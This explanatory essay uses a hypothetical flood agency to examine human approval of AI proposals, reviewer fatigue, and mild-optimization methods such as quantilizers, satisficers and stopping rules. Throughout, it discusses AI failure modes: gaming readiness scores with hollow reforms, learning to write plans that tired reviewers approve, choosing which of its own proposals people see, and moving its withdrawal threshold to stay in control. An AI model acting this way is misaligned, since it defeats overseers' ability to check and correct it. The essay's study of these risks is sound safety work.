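| The riskiest 40 | 5 | 97% | 4.9 |
| The riskiest 10 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |

Turan's own simulation, which used 125 actions by coding agents, shows the same pattern. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. These results show what would happen if attention ran out as Turan assumed, but Turan did not measure the fatigue curve on people, and real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh.

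The benefit depends on accurate sorting. If the 40 proposals contained only three of the six bad ones, the officer would do better to review everything. The agency also shouldn't let the AI do the sorting alone, since it could then decide which of its own proposals people read.

Hiring more officers helps only while their number keeps up with the AI's output. If the flood agency's AI made 1,200 proposals a day, the agency would need 40 officers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical paper, the cost of carrying out a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of checking it still depends on human time. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

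### What the AI's success does to the people who approve

Even with enough officers, people become less able and less willing to refuse the AI as it performs better. This is partly because they lose skill, but even an officer who kept every skill would have less and less reason to object.

Suppose that in the first year the officer is right about whether to shut a gate 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the officer is right in 69 percent of cases, so it makes sense to overrule the AI. By the sixth year, the AI is right 99 percent of the time and the officer, who is out of practice, 80 percent, so the officer is right in only 4 percent of disagreements. It is then sensible for the officer to stop overruling the AI in ordinary conditions, but the agency keeps the officer mainly for emergencies. The AI's record comes mostly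 from minor floods and provides little evidence of how it would handle a major one, and by the time one occurs, the officer has lost the habit of objecting.

Bad proposals also become harder to notice as they become rarer. If there is one a month instead of six a day, an officer reads about 3,600 proposals for each bad one. After ten years without floods, members of parliament would probably have little reason to pay for their own flood engineers, and a committee that wanted to understand the next policy might have nobody to ask except the AI.

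Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger if developers train the AI on people's approvals. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confidently written and easy to skim, so the AI learns to produce such plans, which reviewers then check even less carefully. Approval fails as a proxy for good judgement, even though nobody intended it to.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt better than this account implies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupted them more often. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes and the time available, though one didn't notice they had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study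 of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

The directors therefore can't tell from an approval rate of 98 percent whether they have an excellent AI or an inattentive officer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to find out. The auditor could slip two bad orders a week into the queue, block them from reaching the crews, and record how many the officer refuses. Officers might learn to recognise the planted orders, so these should resemble mistakes the AI has made.

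The case for human approval also differs between questions of fact and questions of value. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that adding people to fact-checking by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would improve accuracy only negligibly. People may come to add just as little to decisions about where to dispatch crews. But there is no set of correct answers to settle whether the fields or the town should flood, so parliament would still have reason to make that choice even if the AI predicted every flood better than any engineer.

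### Making approval harder to give away

The directors could ask for fewer, larger decisions, such as one operating plan for the season instead of 120 orders a day. The officer could then see in one place that all the pumps were heading for the depot. Turan's simulation supports sending people less to review, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions as a batch. However, Yan's experiment suggests that people may use a general rule to put off the decision. A bad paragraph is also easier to hide in a season's plan, so the officer needs days rather than 12 minutes to read it.

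People also need real alternatives. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on economic theories of organizations and reaches a conclusion like Niu's, that whoever proposes the options can gain real authority. Rival drafts help if each is good enough to adopt. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest that people choose between options at important moments instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal.

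Some experimental evidence supports giving people time to deliberate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which making people think before relying on an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although people may like such systems less. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. The district heads could do this months before they vote on the evacuation plan. A duty officer with two hours before the water arrives doesn't have that much time, so the agency has to settle the hard questions before a flood.

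If the dispatch policy expires after three years, the desk returns to the officers unless parliament renews the policy, so the AI can't stay in charge just because parliament is too busy to review it. But once no officer can run the desk by hand, letting the policy lapse would endanger the valley, and parliament will renew it whatever it contains. Parliament could guard against this by requiring a withdrawal test a year before the policy expires, early enough to retrain the officers if they fail.

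Independent advisers could tell parliament what the AI's presentation leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a theory by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole in which advocates supply selective information, but competition between them and the losing side's right to appeal keep this in check. The theory is less reassuring if one advocate can produce far more arguments than the other. Parliament would therefore need to pay for its own engineers, limit how much material each side submits, and keep the agency from deciding whether the engineers' contracts continue. The engineers would also need to write their own advice, because advice written by the agency's AI would add little independent scrutiny.

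## Would it help if the AI optimized less hard?

Officers and parliamentary engineers have to catch bad proposals after the AI has found them. The flood agency's directors could instead have the AI search less. Mild optimization is any method that makes an AI stop short of the highest score it could reach. It would have helped in the example of crews and paperwork, where an AI that stopped spending after the first unit of training would have left the agency more capable. The evidence for these methods comes from theorems and small experiments with language models and simulated agents. Nobody has reported trying them on an institution.

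### Stopping at a good enough score

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set score, then stops looking. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to text. A reward model graded responses for harmlessness from -36 to 0, and people already tended to be satisfied with responses that scored above about -12, so there was little reason to push for higher scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) has a similar aim. Many popular reward models give different grades to equally good responses, and training can optimize a language model for those meaningless differences. Sorting the grades into a few groups led to less reward hacking and better behaviour than training on the original grades. The flood agency could likewise treat all readiness scores from 80 to 90 as equal, so the AI would get no extra reward for raising a plan's score from 84 to 88.

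Much depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable options. Suppose the directors in the crews-and-paperwork example set a target of 2, the score at which capacity peaked:

| How the AI reaches a score of 2 | Training | Paperwork | Total cost | Real capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | -0.4 |
| The cheapest way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The cheapest way once paperwork is four times as productive | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

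A satisficer that takes any acceptable option may choose paperwork alone. One that also saves effort chooses training, because the first unit of training earns points with the least effort. Once paperwork becomes four times as productive, the directors would see the effort-saving AI reach the same target score with less than half the effort, but it would deliver only about a fifth of the capacity.

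The target also has to be low enough. At a target of 6, with the original paperwork, even the cheapest option includes four units of filing and gives a capacity of 1.2. For text, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests estimating the threshold from another model's comparisons or from human feedback, which takes little time, but the directors can't find out as quickly how well a plan would work in a flood.

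### Drawing at random from ordinary actions

A satisficer might also reach its target by building a second AI that maximizes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection and introduces an alternative, the quantilizer, which its researcher Jessica Taylor published in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as reforms weighted by how likely officials are to adopt them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With 1,000 equally likely reforms and $q=0.1$, it picks one of the 100 with the highest expected scores.

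This gives a guarantee about harm that the score overlooks:

$$\text{expected harm}\le\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm of an ordinary action}.$$

Discarding the lower-scoring reforms makes each remaining one $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. Suppose one ordinary reform in 1,000 does harm of 100 and the rest do none. The average harm is 0.1, so the bound is 1 at $q=0.1$ and 10 at $q=0.01$. If the harmful reform has the highest score, the quantilizer reaches these bounds, while a maximizer chooses that reform every time and does harm of 100. The bound holds even if the directors don't know which reform is harmful. But they need a good estimate of the average harm, and harm must never be negative, so that benefits the score overlooks can't cancel it out.

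Taylor also proved that you can't do better than a quantilizer if, as a commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* puts it, all you know about the hidden cost is that ordinary behaviour keeps it within some limit on average. The same commenter says that sampling $N$ ordinary actions and taking the best is simpler and works almost as well. This makes any action at most $N$ times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, so ten samples give the same bound as $q=0.1$.

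Researchers have tested this simpler method, known as best-of-N, on language models. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose with the number of sampled answers, then fell as the reward model's mistakes increasingly determined which answer was selected. A version that treated the reward model's grades more pessimistically kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to tune how hard to select that clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-N with little extra computing. These results suggest that milder selection can improve the real result as well as reduce risk. But the answer to a mathematics problem can be checked in seconds, so it is much easier to notice when selection has gone too far.

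### Preferring better actions without always taking the best

Heitzig and Potham, whose AI tries to increase human power, use soft maximization. The AI chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects to follow. At $\beta=0$ it chooses completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. At $\beta=5$, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely.

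Heitzig and Potham choose $\beta$ to balance two risks. If $\beta$ is too low, the AI will often take actions that reduce people's power even by its own measure. If $\beta$ is too high, the AI will seek out actions that only seem to increase people's power, because its model of the world is wrong or its measure leaves something out. In their earlier paper, they say that some randomness also lets the AI explore and improve its model. They tested the approach in a small grid world, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 during training. In all five runs, the AI fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside to let a simulated person through. So a soft maximizer can complete a multi-step task, but the test didn't examine whether it would avoid exploiting a flawed measure.

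Unlike the quantilizer, soft maximization has no bound based on ordinary behaviour, and its results depend on how many options the AI can think of. Suppose one honest evacuation plan is one bit better than any hollow plan. At $\beta=5$, the AI prefers it to any single hollow plan by 32 to 1. But if the AI can draft 320 slightly different hollow plans, it will pick one of them ten times out of eleven. Documents that are easy to produce could therefore cause trouble even when the measure ranks the plans correctly.

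Marklund and colleagues, who showed how much information a safe objective would need, also proved a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can supply about what they want, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem needs only a mild condition, but the flood agency's directors can't use it to work out which proxy to choose or how much to limit the AI.

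### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers often reward a language model for high grades while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

where $P_0(x)$ is the probability that the trusted version takes action $x$ and $P(x)$ is the new model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as the new model does things that the old one rarely did.

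Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting the AI's divergence from officials' behaviour doesn't help if the errors in the score have a thick enough tail. Suppose the flood agency replaces its readiness score with an uncapped estimate of the damage it has prevented, and once in 10,000 decisions officials submit a freak calculation worth a million points. An AI that submits one once in 1,000 decisions, and otherwise behaves as officials do, raises the average score by 900. The divergence is only about 0.0014, and the agency's capacity has hardly changed. With a thick tail, the AI can find even rarer and more extreme errors that raise the average further at a smaller divergence. A satisficer that picks at random among options above a very high threshold also fails when the tail is thick.

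A score that can't go above 100, such as the agency's readiness score, avoids this failure, but capping a score can cause another. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading AI whose capped rewards give it no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A flood AI with a capped damage score might similarly ignore the difference between a bad flood and the destruction of the town. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would fool one current reward model badly enough to exploit, and found only small gains for a large divergence.

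Training updates can also be kept close to a reference. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model's parameters changed direction much more in training runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions taken from clean training preserved more of the model's ability at mathematical reasoning and delayed its exploitation of shortcuts. The delay is useful if someone stops the training in time.

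### Stopping before the score turns bad

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop optimizing a proxy. They generated many small simulated environments, each with a true reward and a set of proxies, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as the pressure increased.

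Their stopping rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At an angle of zero, the two rank all policies in the same order, and at 90 degrees the proxy gives no guidance. Training stops once

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in behaviour}}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the overall size of the proxy reward. While the proxy rises steeply, every true reward within the angle must rise with it. Once the gains become small enough, at least one possible true reward would start to fall, so the agent stops in case that is the real one.

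In tests, the rule always prevented the fall, but it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when further optimization might reduce the reward under even one possible goal. If the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the agent can do as badly as one with no stopping rule.

A looser version of the rule shows how this could happen at the flood agency. Suppose the AI must stop spending when another unit of money would add less than 1.1 points to the score. In the crews-and-paperwork example, it stops just before turning to paperwork, and capacity reaches 1.8 out of a possible 2. A cautious limit of 2 points stops it at a capacity of 1. With a limit of 0.9 points it never stops, because another unit spent on paperwork always adds 1 point. If paperwork becomes four times as productive, even the 1.1-point limit no longer stops the AI,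 although the directors haven't changed it.

Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so Maier and colleagues propose leaving a safety margin or limiting the size of the model. But judging whether a margin is wide enough requires some idea of where the danger begins. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle directly when experts can judge true performance, even if those judgements are expensive. The agency's withdrawal tests could supply some of them, most reliably for the kinds of reform that the agency had already tried.

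### When ordinary practice is already hollow

Quantilizers and closeness penalties both treat ordinary behaviour as fairly safe. The intuition in *When to use quantilization* is that people may forget to account for some failures in an AI's reward, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That assumption fails here, because governments often make the mistake of copying only the forms of successful states, and the readiness score gives such reforms full marks.

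Suppose 300 of 1,000 ordinary reforms are hollow. At $q=0.1$, the quantilizer's bound allows the share of hollow reforms to rise to ten times 30 percent, which is more than 100 percent, so the bound gives no protection. If hollow reforms also get the highest scores, all 100 candidates will be hollow, and the AI will always choose a hollow reform, though one that a government might well have adopted.

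*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a calculation with five possible outputs that isolates this problem. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, limiting how far the policy can move raises the true reward to 0.60, while strong selection lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the same limit can lead to a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that staying close to the starting policy helps only if the proxy's errors are on outputs that policy rarely produces.

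The directors could build a better starting distribution. An auditor might examine 200 past reforms and keep only those that had helped crews in a later drill. This would be slow, but the AI wouldn't have designed those reforms to pass the check. If only 1 percent of the reforms left on the list were hollow, the bound at $q=0.1$ would be 10 percent. But the list would exclude any good reform that nobody had tried.

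### Many small steps and stronger rivals

The quantilizer's bound covers one choice at a time. Suppose that each month officials have a one in ten chance of moving a third of the pumps to the riverside depot. If these decisions are independent, the chance that all the pumps are there after three months is 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could choose the move every month if that option scored highest, and then all the pumps would certainly end up there. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The agency could reduce the problem by having the AI choose whole three-month plans. The chance of all the pumps ending up at the depot would then be at most 1 percent.

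The AI's own reforms can also change what counts as ordinary. Suppose the agency uses each year's choices as the next year's starting distribution. After three years at $q=0.1$, the AI draws from the top 0.1 percent of the original reforms. In the earlier example with one disastrous reform, the bound on expected harm rises from 1 to 100.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of training in which the experimenters updated the reward model. Overoptimization became less severe with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, but it left less room to optimize. For the flood agency, this would mean returning to the audited list of reforms every year and testing the score against new drills.

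Competition pushes agencies to optimize harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a report on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that turning up a quantilizer's risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If a ministry gives grants to the flood agencies with the highest readiness scores, directors who see a neighbour score 95 may accept more risk by lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01. Their scores rise at once, but the bound on harm becomes ten times as high, and they might not see the damage for decades.

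*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for managing risks from advanced AI, is sceptical for a related reason. It expects limited optimization to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because the limits apply to all of an agent's planning, including the useful parts. It considers training over short horizons with human approval, as in MONA, more promising. The best-of-N experiments are evidence against the general claim that mildness makes results worse, but they tested single answers rather than long plans. Where mildness does reduce the score, an agency that is the only one to adopt it will look worse than its neighbours.

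### Would a mild AI still take over the work?

Mild optimization does little to prevent substitution, because officers who stop practising lose skill no matter how hard the AI searches for improvements. In the earlier figures for the dispatch desk, a satisficer with a 35-minute target could stop once it was recommending orders, but by then unaided responses had slowed by ten minutes.

A very modest target, such as a 50-minute response time, might have helped. The AI could have stopped after drafting orders, and the officers would still have made the decisions and kept their skills. But the directors would have had to guess which response time the agency could reach without weakening its staff. A target for how the officers perform without the AI would be more direct.

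A quantilizer's effect depends on when the agency recorded ordinary behaviour. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would avoid handing decisions to a maximizing AI if doing so was bizarre under its starting distribution. Giving the dispatch desk to an AI would probably have been bizarre in flood agencies' records from 2015. Handing work to an AI is now ordinary, so it may be among the most common reforms in a distribution based on recent behaviour. A distribution based on older records would make the quantilizer less likely to choose it, but would also leave out many useful tools.

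The AI might also build or choose its own successor. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the next system a quantilizer too. If the flood agency asks a mild AI to design better dispatch software, the agency should check how hard the new software optimizes. That check is separate from the choice of $\beta$, and so is Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence, which is to make the AI plan for its own failure.

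### When should the AI withdraw?

The proposal for an AI that withdraws once people can govern themselves addresses dependence. It is a form of satisficing in which the target is other people's competence. The proposal limits how long the AI stays but not how hard it optimizes before then, and it depends on someone recognizing when people are ready.

An AI that relies on a score that doesn't reflect real competence will withdraw too early. If the dispatch AI leaves because it takes the sixth year's 18-minute responses as proof of competence, the water will reach the town an hour before the crews respond. The AI could make the same mistake with a checklist of good institutions, since a district can appoint a monitor and publish a scale of penalties in an afternoon. An AI that counts its own withdrawal as success would also have a reason to make the district look ready.

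An AI that stays until people meet a standard will never leave if nobody can meet it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulates a learner whose target is higher than any of its options can deliver. Every option keeps falling short, so the learner never settles on one. Likewise, if the officers had to match the AI's 18 minutes before it would leave, the AI could go on reorganizing the agency forever. The paper compares a fixed target with one that the learner adjusts from what it observes. But an AI that adjusted its own withdrawal threshold could lower it to leave early or raise it to stay.

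The directors could instead base the threshold on the river and require an average unaided response of 90 minutes or less, which would leave half an hour before the water reaches the town. Suppose individual drills vary with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, as before, and the officers' true average is 105 minutes. If the AI leaves after the first drill that meets the threshold, it has about a 50 percent chance of leaving too early within a year of four drills. If it leaves only when all four drills average 90 minutes or less, the chance is about 2 percent. Officers with a true average of 80 minutes would pass this four-drill test about 91 percent of the time.

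Even a fair test covers only the conditions in the drills, so the AI could first hand back the desk for one dry season, with an auditor authorized to recall the AI if responses slow down. The agency would also need to keep paying for training and drills after the AI has gone. If it replaces the AI with another supplier's system the following spring, the officers will again stop practising.
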